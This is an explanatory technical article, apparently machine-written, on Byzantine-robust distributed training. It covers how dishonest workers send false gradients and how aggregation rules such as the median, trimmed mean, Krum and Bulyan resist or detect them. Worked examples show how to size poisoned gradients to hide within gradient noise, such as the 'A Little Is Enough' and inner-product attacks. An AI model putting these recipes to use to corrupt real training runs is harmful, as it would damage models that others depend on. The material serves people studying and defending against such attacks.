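# How the size of an attack on robust distributed training affects its detection and its damage

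## How workers share training and how one can corrupt it

A machine-learning model learns through many small corrections to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on some examples. The gradient of the loss, a vector with one entry per parameter, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters a short step the opposite way and then computes a new gradient. For a large model, this takes far too long on one machine. A common remedy is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data, as *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) explains. The machines that compute gradients are called workers, and a server combines what they send.

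The server does not normally recompute the gradients that workers send, so one dishonest or broken worker can send a false one. A very large false gradient is easy to detect and reject, and a very small one does little damage in a single round. False gradients of intermediate size can look like honest ones and still slow training or damage the model.

The risk of a worker corrupting the training may seem remote when a company uses its own hardware, but it is greater when strangers supply the machines. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers and paid contributors could help train over the internet without anyone's permission. *Agora* (2026), another system for internet-scale training, treats its participants as untrusted and checks that each joining machine runs an unmodified program, since altered code might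 corrupt the gradients.

### One round of training

The standard procedure is synchronous stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the version on which most later work builds. Each round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to all n workers.
2. Each worker draws a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and returns it.
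3. The server combines the n messages into one vector F(g₁, …, gₙ) and takes a step: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ·F(g₁, …, gₙ), where γ is the learning rate.

"Synchronous" means the server finishes one round before it begins the next. If a message doesn't arrive, the server in this model treats it as zero. In ordinary training, F is the average.

In some versions, the workers send back updated parameters instead of gradients. In Covenant-72B, each participant takes 30 steps alone and then sends a heavily compressed version of the total change. The server still has to combine vectors it did not compute, so these versions have the same weakness.

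### What a Byzantine worker may do

The name "Byzantine" comes from a computer reliability problem posed in 1982, in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree by messenger on whether to attack a city, while some of them are traitors. Yang, Gang and Bajwa recount the problem in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019). A Byzantine worker may send the server anything, so it is much harder to handle than a crashed worker, which only stops sending messages.

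*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the 2017 work, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of false messages, alongside malice. Theory treats these causes alike. It assumes that f of the n workers are Byzantine, a fraction δ = f/n, and usually that f is less than half of n. If f were half or more, the false messages could look like the honest group's, and no rule for combining messages could tell them apart.

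Byzantine workers may also collude, for instance by all sending the same vector. Papers differ in how much they assume these workers know. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) assumes they know nearly everything, including all the data in the system, the programs of the workers and the server, and even the random bits that the server generates. The attacker in that paper can also take over a different set of workers each round. Few real attackers could do all this, but a guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against any weaker one.

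*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attacker that needs to see only the data of the workers it controls. If all workers draw on the same kind of data, those workers are a fair sample of the rest, so the attacker can use them to estimate the average and spread of the honest gradients.

### One worker controls a plain average

Suppose that workers 1 to n − 1 send g₁, …, gₙ₋₁ and that an attacker who controls worker n would like the average to equal some vector U. Worker n sends

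gₙ = n·U − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

The n messages now add up to n·U, so their average is U.

Blanchard and colleagues give this proof for any weighted sum in which every worker has a non-zero weight. Chen and colleagues assume an all-knowing attacker who can foresee the server's random choices, so averaging a random subset of the messages does not help against that attacker.

The exact version requires the sum of the other gradients, but an attacker who cannot see them can often estimate the sum well enough. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) points out that the workers' updates change little from one round to the next near the end of training, so the attacker can subtract its own last contribution from the previous global model and use the remainder as an estimate.

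To control the average this way, the attacker must send a conspicuous message. For example, if nine of ten workers are honest and send 1 for a single parameter, an attacker who wants the average to be −1 must send 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. This is 20 units from the honest mean, the average of the gradients that the honest workers sent. More generally, if all f Byzantine workers send the honest mean plus a shift D, the plain average moves by δ·D. The damage to an average therefore grows in proportion to D, without limit, but a larger D is also easier to detect. Yang and colleagues remark that with many workers the false gradient has to be so large that the server is likely to notice it.

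A server can call a message large only by comparison with something, and the natural comparison is with how far honest messages stray.

### Why honest workers disagree

Honest workers disagree even when they draw on exactly the same data, because each computes its gradient on a different random batch. This random spread around the true gradient is gradient noise, and σ stands for its standard deviation. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, start from the basic fact about it: the variance falls in inverse proportion to the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves σ. (Workers whose data differ in kind disagree for a further reason, which has a section of its own.)

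The noise in a worker's gradient can be much larger than the signal. McCandlish and colleagues define the noise scale as the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Dividing the noise scale by the batch size gives the squared error of a worker's gradient relative to the squared length of the true gradient. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found that the noise scale rose from 2,000 to 100,000 over the main phase of training. For a worker with a batch of 1,000 images, the relative squared error would then rise from 2 to 100, so the noise would be 1.4 times as long as the true gradient at first and ten times as long later. By that stage, a server that rejected every message pointing well away from the average would be rejecting honest workers.

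*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures gradient noise using the lengths of gradients that data-parallel training already produces. Averaging cancels noise, so the averaged gradient tends to be shorter than the individual ones, and the difference in length shows how much noise there was.

### Two units of attack scale

The literature measures the size of a false gradient in two ways, each of which comes from a well-known attack.

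Baruch and colleagues introduced the within-noise shift, also known as "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE). For each parameter, the Byzantine workers send the honest mean shifted up or down by z·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the honest mean for some parameter is 0.40 and σ is 0.20, a downward shift with z = 1.5 gives 0.40 − 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) measures the size of an attack in multiples of the honest mean. In its attack, usually called inner product manipulation (IPM), Byzantine workers send the honest mean multiplied by −ε, which reverses the gradient. With the same honest mean of 0.40, ε = 0.5 gives −0.20. The software library *ByzFL* (2025) includes both attacks in its standard set, so papers often report them side by side.

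Converting between the units is easy for a single parameter. A message of −ε times the honest mean lies (1 + ε) honest means away from it, so

z = (1 + ε) × |honest mean| / σ.

The exchange rate depends on the ratio of the honest mean to the noise, and that ratio does not stay put. Suppose that late in training the honest mean has dropped from 0.40 to 0.04 while σ is still 0.20:

| | Early: honest mean 0.40 | Late: honest mean 0.04 |
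|---|---|---|
| Message for z = 1.5 | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| The same message as a multiple of the honest mean | 0.25 | −6.5 |
| Message for ε = 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Its distance from the honest mean in standard deviations | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The shift with z = 1.5 is equally well hidden early and late in training. Early on, it still points in the right direction and would only shorten the step. Later, it is a reversed gradient six and a half times as long as the honest one. The attack with ε = 0.5 becomes harder to detect as training proceeds. At the start it is fairly exposed, at three standard deviations, but by the end it is well within the noise. Describing an attack as "small" is therefore not very informative without the unit and the stage of training.

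### How far the noise really stays constant

The drift occurs because the true gradient approaches zero as training nears a minimum of the loss, while the gradients from random batches still vary. Xie and colleagues base their attack on this and conclude that a median taken parameter by parameter becomes easier to reverse as training gets closer to the minimum.

Measurements confirm that the ratio of noise to signal rises as training progresses. Besides the ImageNet figures, Aach and colleagues found this rise across more than 400 runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators with up to a billion parameters. The ratio differed greatly by task, reaching about a million tokens for the language models but only hundreds of images for the generators. It also depends on the learning rate, which changed the measured value by nearly a factor of ten in one comparison.

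"The noise stays constant" is a simplification all the same, and it fails in more than one direction:

- The honest mean never quite reaches zero, because it is itself an average of noisy gradients. With 100 honest workers, it typically stays around a tenth of σ even when the true gradient has vanished.
- Developers often enlarge the batch as training goes on. *LIBRA* (2026) gives the example of LLaMA 3, which went from 4 million tokens per batch to 16 million. If the number of workers stays the same, that halves σ.
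- The noise may grow. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, moved the parameters of OLMo2 language models away from their starting values and found that the variance rose with the distance. They moved the parameters in random directions, though, and did not follow an actual training run.
- Part of the noise may shrink with the gradient. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, found that a noise model with one fixed part and one part proportional to the gradient suited their runs of GPT-2, a small language model. They also found heavy tails, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than under a bell curve. That makes the standard deviation, and with it z, a shakier ruler.

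The basic pattern still holds, because the measured ratio does rise. But the tenfold change in the table is an illustration, and how far the two units diverge in a given run depends on the batch schedule and the task.

### Resisting and detecting

A server can defend itself against false messages in two ways, which *PIRATE* (2019) labels tolerance-based and detection-based. Tolerance-based defenses limit what a false message can do, and detection-based defenses find out which worker sent it.

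Resisting is the job of a robust aggregation rule, such as a median, which replaces the plain average. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, make the idea exact. A rule is robust if there is a constant κ such that, whatever the Byzantine workers send,

‖output − honest mean‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean).

This guarantee holds even if the server does not know which workers are honest, but it does not make the server immune to attack. The same paper proves that no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, this bound is one third, so for any rule there are cases in which the output lies at least 0.58 times the typical honest spread from the honest mean. The allowed error is proportional to the noise, which remains even after the gradient has shrunk. The thesis *Theoretical Foundations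 of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) holds that a robust rule alone does not make training provably safe, and cites the two attacks above as the reason.

Detecting the Byzantine worker could help more, because the server can then ignore it altogether. Blanchard and colleagues note that even plain averaging would withstand the attack if the server gave that worker a weight of zero. To do this, the server must identify the worker without also excluding honest workers who drew an unusual batch.

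Real systems mix the two. In Covenant-72B, a validator tests whether submissions lower the loss on small samples of data and uses the scores to choose whose work enters the round. The system also rescales submissions relative to their median length, whether or not any worker is suspected, so that none can dominate through size. *SENTINEL* (2026) focuses on detection in training where each worker holds only some of the model's layers, and it caught various attacks in networks of hundreds of workers.

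An attack that gets past these defences can do three kinds of damage. It can slow convergence, so that the model needs more rounds to reach the same loss. It can leave an error floor, which is an error that remains however long training runs. With the robust method of Chen and colleagues, the guaranteed bound on that error is up to √f times the best achievable without faults. An attack can also lower the finished model's accuracy. Baruch and colleagues cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50% by corrupting a fifth of the workers.

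## How aggregation rules respond as a false message grows

The damage a false message can do in one round depends on the rule the server uses in place of the average. The best-known rules are memoryless, meaning they use only the current round's messages. A simple way to compare them is to hold the honest messages fixed, move the false ones away from the honest mean, and see how the output changes.

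Suppose seven workers train a model with a single parameter. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the honest mean is 1.0. The other two are Byzantine and both send the same value x. The plain average is (5 + 2x)/7. It is 0.986 for x = 0.95, 0.914 for x = 0.7 and −2.143 for x = −10, and it falls without limit as x decreases.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter j, the server sorts the n values it received and outputs the middle one:

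outputⱼ = median of (g₁)ⱼ, …, (gₙ)ⱼ.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also sorts the values, but then removes the f largest and f smallest and averages the remaining n − 2f. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules for distributed training in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

In the example, the median is the fourth of seven sorted values. As the attackers lower x from 1.0 to 0.9, their two copies of x are in the middle of the list, so the median equals x. If they lower x further, the median stays at the honest value of 0.9, whether x is 0.7, −10 or −1,000,000.

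The trimmed mean falls more slowly. It is 0.967 at x = 0.95 and reaches 0.9 only at x = 0.8, but it too stays at 0.9 as x falls further.

So the error of both rules levels off at 0.1 instead of returning to zero. The trimmed mean removes both copies of −10, but the server doesn't know which end of the list is false, so it also removes the honest values 1.1 and 1.2 and averages 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Sending −10 does no more damage than sending 0.7, and it is easier to notice. In experiments, Yin and colleagues found that a few moderate messages can cause a significant loss of performance.

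The breakdown point of a rule is the Byzantine fraction beyond which attackers can push the output as far as they like. It is zero for the plain average, one half for the median, and the fraction removed at each end for the trimmed mean, which is two sevenths here. Staying below the breakdown point is a weak guarantee, because it ensures only that the error is finite.

### Geometric median

The geometric median works with whole messages. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

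output = the v that minimises ‖v − g₁‖ + … + ‖v − gₙ‖.

With one parameter, this is the ordinary median, so the example gives the same numbers as before. With more parameters, each message in effect pulls the output towards itself with one unit of force, however far away it is, and the output rests where the forces cancel. As a false message moves outwards, the direction of its pull may change but the strength does not, so the output approaches a limit. The breakdown point is again one half.

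Chen, Su and Xu average the workers' messages in groups and then take the geometric median of the group averages. Grouping reduces the noise but makes the method easier to break. Yin and colleagues point out that it fails if every group contains one Byzantine worker.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

A server could also use only the most typical message. The obvious choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding attackers can defeat this rule. In the example, one attacker sends −65 and the other sends −10. The first attacker's message moves the average of all seven messages to (5 − 65 − 10)/7 = −10, which matches the second attacker's message. The server chooses that message because the average is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances.

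Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose instead, ignores distant messages when it scores a candidate:

score(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 messages gⱼ nearest to gᵢ.

The rule outputs the message with the lowest score, and ties go to the lowest-numbered worker. The proof requires n > 2f + 2, which the example's seven workers, two of them attackers, just satisfy. With these numbers, each candidate has three neighbours.

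Krum selects x when x is between 1.0 and 0.8, partly because the two attackers are at distance zero from each other. When x is between 0.8 and about 0.64, Krum selects the honest 0.8, which has a low score because the attackers are close to it. Below 0.64, the attackers are far enough from 0.8 that its score rises above those of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and Krum again selects a value from the middle of the honest group. Its error is therefore largest for moderate false messages and smaller for extreme ones.

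Multi-Krum averages the m messages with the lowest scores, and m is often set to n − f. Bareilles and colleagues define the score using n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than the original Krum. With m = 5, the output in the example is 0.98 for x = 0.95 and 0.82 for x = 0.7. Once x falls below about 0.59, the five lowest scores all belong to honest workers, and the output is exactly 1.0.

| Rule | x = 0.95 | x = 0.7 | x = −10 |
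|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.986 | 0.914 | −2.143 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean, two removed at each end | 0.967 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Krum, workers numbered from the lowest honest value | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.0 |

The plain average is closer to the honest mean than any robust rule at x = 0.95 and at x = 0.7, which is about two standard deviations away. The median is closer than the average only when x is below 0.65. The exact crossing point means little in such a small example, but the reason for it is general. Two attackers out of seven move the plain average by two sevenths of their own shift, but they can move the output of a rule that relies on the middle of the group by the whole shift, as long as they stay in the middle.

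Krum's formal guarantee is also weaker than it may seem. Blanchard and colleagues prove that its expected output points broadly along the true gradient g, provided that

η·√d·σ < ‖g‖,

where d is the number of parameters, σ is the noise in each, and η is a factor that grows with n and f. For 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, their formula gives η ≈ 20.8. The noise in a worker's whole gradient would have to be about a twentieth as long as the gradient itself. At the ImageNet noise scale of 2,000 quoted earlier for the start of training, each worker would need a batch of some 860,000 images. Krum can work without meeting this condition, but then the proof says nothing about it. Blanchard and colleagues themselves note that where the gradient is smaller than this threshold, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

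### The sensitivity curve

Statisticians have a standard plot for this kind of response. The sensitivity curve, which John Tukey introduced, shows how far the output moves when someone adds a false value z to a set of honest ones:

SC(z) = N × (output with z − output without z),

where N is the number of values including z. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, extend it to several identical false vectors. They read three properties from the curve:

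- its greatest height, which is the worst error that a false message can cause;
- its steepness or jumps, which show how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a message;
- its rejection point, beyond which a false message has no effect at all.

The plain average's curve is an unbounded straight line. In the example, where N is 7, it reaches −22 at x = −10. The median's curve falls steeply to −0.7 and then stays flat. Multi-Krum's curve falls to about −1.3 near x = 0.7, then returns to zero in steps and stays there.

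The most damaging attack depends on how the aggregation rule responds to larger messages. Against the median, damage levels off once the false message is large enough, so its size beyond that point hardly matters. Multi-Krum rejects very large messages, so they do no damage, and the most damaging message is somewhat smaller than the size at which rejection begins.

Schroth and colleagues turn this into a general method in which the attacker computes the curve for a given rule and sends the value at which it peaks. The peak usually occurs in many directions, and pushes in random directions partly cancel from one round to the next, so the attack also keeps each round's push close to the direction of the last.

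They tested the attack at the peak on a simulated network of 30 machines that exchange models directly, with no server. The tasks were a small regression problem and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For comparison, they also ran the within-noise shift and an attack that sends very large values. The targets included the Huber estimator, which limits the pull of distant messages, and a rule with a curve like Multi-Krum's that repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average. The attack at the peak did more damage to both than either alternative, and on MNIST it reduced models trained with the Huber estimator to random guessing.

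The recipe was not always the most harmful attack. For a rule that clips distant messages, they found no value that was both at the peak of the rule's response curve and consistent in direction over time. When the clipping threshold adapted to the messages, sending huge values did the most harm. If a defence picks a different rule at random each round, its curve is the average of those rules' curves. The curve for the plain average has no limit, so a defence that includes it has no limit either.

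These results come from small tasks and assume that the attacker knows the rule and can see the honest messages. They still show why surviving very large false values is poor evidence of robustness. For any rule with a rejection point, the curve is zero at those values.

### One bad coordinate among a million

When a model has many parameters, an attacker can choose both how far to move and how to divide that distance among the parameters. This creates a weakness in rules that compare whole messages.

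Suppose a model has a million parameters, each with gradient noise σ = 0.01. An honest message is then about σ√d = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from the true gradient, although no single coordinate is far off. Two honest messages are about √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 apart. If an attacker sends the honest mean with one coordinate shifted by 10, that message is also about 14.1 from each honest message, so distance doesn't distinguish it from them, even though the shifted coordinate is wrong by 1,000 standard deviations. If two of 11 workers send this vector, Krum will select it because the two copies are at distance zero from each other.

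*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes this weakness and shows that the error allowed in a single coordinate can grow like √d. Its attack exploits the many poor solutions where a neural network's training can settle, so training can converge, as the proofs guarantee, and still produce a useless model. The attack was highly effective against existing rules on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

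The geometric median has the same weakness to a lesser degree. If two of the 11 workers send a message extremely far out along one coordinate, the output lands about 2.1 from the honest mean, or some 215 standard deviations, all of it in that coordinate. The coordinate-wise median would typically move by about a quarter of one standard deviation in that coordinate. The attackers could shift every coordinate of the coordinate-wise median this way at once, for a total error of about 2.7. Its overall error is therefore no smaller, but it prevents the attackers from concentrating that error in one coordinate.

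*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers a harsher case, in which a different minority of the workers' values may be false in each coordinate, so every message may contain a false value. The paper proves that any rule that outputs one of the received messages, such as Krum, fails in this setting.

Bulyan, the remedy proposed in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, combines the two approaches:

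1. The server runs a rule such as Krum on the n messages, sets the chosen message aside, and repeats this on the rest until it has n − 2f messages.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

With 11 workers and two attackers, a server using Bulyan selects seven messages, of which at least five are honest, and averages the three values closest to the median in each coordinate. If the vector with the shifted coordinate is selected, its false value is too far from that coordinate's median to enter the average. A false value enters the average only if it is about as close to the median as the honest values it displaces. Bulyan's output therefore stays near the honest values in every coordinate as a false message moves to infinity.

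The paper proves that if the total length of the noise stays fixed, the error still possible in each coordinate shrinks like 1/√d, which is the size of ordinary noise in one coordinate. In its experiments, training with Bulyan converged as if only honest workers had taken part, although it needed larger batches.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates slightly less than a quarter of the workers being Byzantine, while Krum tolerates almost half. It is also slower than a median because it compares every pair of messages, and the number of pairs grows with the square of n. An attacker can still shift every coordinate by an amount within the noise.

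### How small the error can be

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, ask for more than a finite error. Let ρ² be a bound on the expected squared distance between any two honest messages. A rule is a robust aggregator if there is a constant c such that, for every Byzantine fraction δ up to some maximum δₘₐₓ,

expected ‖output − honest mean‖² ≤ c·δ·ρ².

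In the seven-worker example, the average squared distance between honest messages, ρ², is 0.05 and δ is 2/7, so δρ² is about 0.014. The median's squared error on the flat stretch is 0.1² = 0.01, so c ≈ 0.7. Krum's largest squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, so c ≈ 2.8.

As with κ, the bound depends on the spread of the honest messages, not on the size of the false one. Adding workers does not lower it if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For every rule, some honest messages give a squared error of at least order δρ², even with infinitely many workers.

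Honest messages can include rare extreme values. Suppose one worker in ten sends a large value and the rest send zero. The server receives the same messages whether the large values are honest or false. The correct output differs between these two cases, so any output is wrong in at least one of them.

If extreme values are very rare, rules can do better. Yin and colleagues study workers that each hold N data points and compute gradients on all of them. For strongly convex problems, whose loss curves upwards like a bowl, they show that the best achievable error is of order

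(1/√N) × (δ + 1/√n),

and that the trimmed mean attains it, apart from factors that depend on the number of parameters, when large deviations are rare enough. The part due to attackers is proportional to δ here, while the bound of Karimireddy and colleagues makes the error proportional to √δ. With a tenth of the workers Byzantine, that is 0.1 against 0.32 times the noise. The heavy tails that researchers have measured in the gradients of language models make the less favourable figure more relevant there.

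The definition also requires the error to be zero when there are no attackers, and several popular rules fail this test. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of honest values with density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1. These values have a mean of 1.5 but a median of about 1.26, so a median is wrong by about 0.24 even without attackers, however many workers there are.

They saw the same effect in training. They altered MNIST so that half of the images belonged to one digit, a quarter to a second, and so on, and gave each of 16 honest workers one random image at a time. Krum, the median and the geometric median treated the gradients from rare digits as outliers. The models learned only the two most common digits, and accuracy stopped at about 75 per cent, the share of those two digits in the data. The trimmed mean avoided this problem, as did their own rule, centred clipping, which pulls distant messages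 inwards.

This test was deliberately severe, using batches of one image. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that medians and Krum may be good enough for ordinary image recognition with large batches, because the noise is then nearly bell-shaped. When Schroth and colleagues trained on MNIST without attackers, the plain average and Multi-Krum reached about 98 per cent accuracy, and the two medians reached about 96 per cent.

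### A proof for Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum was popular for years without a proof that it is robust. Blanchard and colleagues had proved a guarantee for a slower version that runs Krum again after each selection, and left open the version that scores the messages once and keeps the best m. Bareilles and colleagues settled the question in 2026, using the coefficient κ introduced earlier, which multiplies the average squared distance of honest messages from their mean. They prove that for m = n − f, the coefficient is at most

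κ ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) × ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )².

They also improve the bounds for Krum. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, list earlier bounds for the other rules. For ten workers, two of them Byzantine, the formulas give:

| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.33 | 7.1 |
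| Geometric median | 0.33 | 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 8 | 1.33 | 4.4 |

The value 0.33 is the universal minimum f/(n − 2f). Multi-Krum's higher minimum comes from a simple construction. Two honest workers send −1, six send 0, and two attackers send a value just below 1. The attackers' values are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum keeps the attackers and discards the two honest workers at −1. Its output is about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25, even though the attackers' messages are no further from the centre of the group than some honest ones.

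Multi-Krum has a better guarantee than Krum, which fits practitioners' preference for it. But the ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust in every case. The upper bound is also loose when there are few attackers. With no attackers, Multi-Krum with m = n is the plain average and makes no error, but the bound still allows κ = 1.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

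Most of these rules need a value for f. The trimmed mean removes f values from each end, and Krum uses f to set how many neighbours it counts. In practice, the server must use an estimate, f̂.

Underestimating the number of attackers matters only if the false messages are large. Suppose the server in the seven-worker example expects one attacker and removes only one value at each end. For x = 0.95 the result is 0.98, which is better than the 0.967 from removing two. For x = 0.7 the result is 0.9 either way. For x = −10 it is −1.24, because one copy of −10 remains in the average. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove more generally that if the estimate f̂ is below the true number f, a rule that is robust against f̂ attackers can have an unlimited error, and training can diverge.

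An estimate that is too high is safer but has a cost. They show that for f̂ ≥ f, the coefficient κ cannot be below

f̂ / (n − f − f̂),

and that one rule comes within a constant factor of this, a combination of Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing, which first averages each message with those closest to it. With 16 workers and four attackers, the minimum rises from 0.5 for a correct estimate to 1.4 for f̂ = 7.

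They tested this by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean. The four Byzantine workers sent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. When the workers' data were similar, the final accuracies were:

| Estimate f̂ | No attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 77.7% | 75.8% |
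| 7 | 77.9% | 74.0% |

Guessing would achieve 10 per cent accuracy. When f̂ = 3, the rule removes three values at each end of every coordinate. The four false numbers are positive or negative at random, so all four have the same sign in only about one coordinate out of eight, and one of them remains after the removal only in those coordinates. Even so, accuracy fell from 76 to 26 per cent.

Overestimating did far less harm. With f̂ = 7, the server averages only the two middle values of 16, which makes the trimmed mean a median. The result was less than two percentage points worse than with the correct estimate, but the gap grew to about 11 points when the workers' data differed strongly.

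These figures favour a high estimate, but they come from an attack that sends crude noise, against which removing too few values is disastrous. Attackers who keep their messages within the honest range can still do damage when the server removes enough values. In the seven-worker example, at x = 0.95, each additional value removed from each end moves the output further from the honest mean, from 0.986 with none removed to 0.95 with three.

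## Small shifts hidden in gradient noise

Baruch and colleagues showed that an attacker can do harm by moving every parameter a short way, within the noise of the gradients. Research on Byzantine workers before 2019 had mostly assumed that an attacker must move at least some parameters a long way. In their attack, the f Byzantine workers compute honest gradients on their own data and pool them to estimate the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ for each parameter j. They then all send the same vector, with μⱼ + z·σⱼ in position j.

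Each false value looks ordinary because some honest values are just as far from the mean. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 16 per cent of honest values are more than one standard deviation above the mean, and about 7 per cent are more than 1.5 standard deviations above it. With 39 honest workers, that is about six values per parameter above the first threshold and two or three above the second. A cut-off tight enough to exclude the false value would exclude these too. An honest message with a million parameters has roughly 160,000 values more than one standard deviation above the mean.

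Honest errors fall on both sides of the mean and largely cancel when the server combines many workers' gradients, but the false errors all fall on the same side, round after round, so they add up over time. The attack ignores which way the gradient points, so its shift lengthens the honest step in some coordinates and shortens or reverses it in others.

The attacker's estimates are rough if it sees only its own workers' data. With 12 workers, its estimate of the honest mean is typically off by σ/√12, or about 0.29σ, in each coordinate.

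### How honest outliers hand over the median

Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. For each parameter, the server sorts the 50 values and takes the median, which is the midpoint of the 25th and 26th values. The attackers send 24 copies of a value v somewhat above the honest mean. If two honest workers happen to have even higher values, the copies of v rank 3rd to 26th from the top. The 25th and 26th values are then both v, so the median is v.

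The attackers need 26 values at or above v. They supply 24 themselves and rely on honest outliers for the other two. They must find the largest v that two honest values will probably exceed.

In general, the number of honest outliers they need is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The first version of the paper by Baruch and colleagues then takes the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n,

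where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For n = 50 and f = 24, s is 2, the right-hand side is 48/50 = 0.96, and z is 1.75.

This formula has the wrong denominator. It counts all 50 workers, but only the 26 honest values are random. Beyond 1.75 standard deviations lies 4 per cent of the curve, and 4 per cent of 26 is one worker, when the attack needs two. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey that benchmarks attacks and defences, divide by the number of honest workers:

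Φ(z) < (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋)/(n − f).

This gives 24/26 = 0.923 and z ≈ 1.43. On average, two of the 26 honest values exceed that distance. The correction probably dates from 2019. A reviewer of the version that Baruch and colleagues submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS wrote the right-hand side as (n − f − s)/(n − f), which is the same expression rearranged.

| Workers n | Byzantine f | z, first version | z, corrected |
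|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 249 | 2.65 | 2.41 |
| 50 | 24 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| 51 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 | 0 |

The limit on the shift depends heavily on the Byzantine fraction. Attackers who make up nearly half of a large group need only a couple of honest outliers to move the median to a value of their choice, and the most extreme honest values in a group that size lie far out. Two attackers among 20 workers would need nine outliers, which is half of the honest workers, so they can't move the median this way.

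Even the corrected value does not guarantee that the median reaches v. With 26 honest values drawn from a normal distribution, at least two exceed 1.43σ in about 60 per cent of coordinates, and at least two exceed 1.75σ in 28 per cent. In the other coordinates, the median falls somewhat short of v but is still near the top of the honest range.

An attacker facing only a median gains nothing by hiding its shift in the gradient noise. If the 24 attackers sent enormous values, the median would be the midpoint of the two highest honest values, which averages about 1.8σ above the mean. Hiding helps against rules that discard values far from the middle.

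### Why larger shifts still worked

The main experiments by Baruch and colleagues had 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine. To control the median, the attackers would need 14 of the 39 honest workers to have values beyond v. The formula then gives a maximum shift of 0.60σ in its first form, or 0.36σ in its corrected form. The experiments used larger shifts of 1.5σ and 1σ. Baruch and colleagues chose 1.5σ as a cautious reduction from the 1.75σ in their 50-worker example, but that example had twice as many attackers.

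The attack still worked, because a false value can do harm if it is among the values the server averages, even if it isn't the median. The trimmed mean in these experiments was a variant that averages the n − 2f values nearest the median. Suppose that about ten of the 51 workers are Byzantine and z = 1. The false values pull the median up to about 0.3σ, which leaves them only 0.7σ away from it. About 20 honest values are closer, so the 31 values the server keeps include all ten false ones. The output ends up about 0.5σ too high, compared with 0.2σ for a plain average.

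The version of the trimmed mean that removes f values from each end does somewhat better here. It removes about a third of the false values along with the highest honest ones, and its output is about 0.3σ too high.

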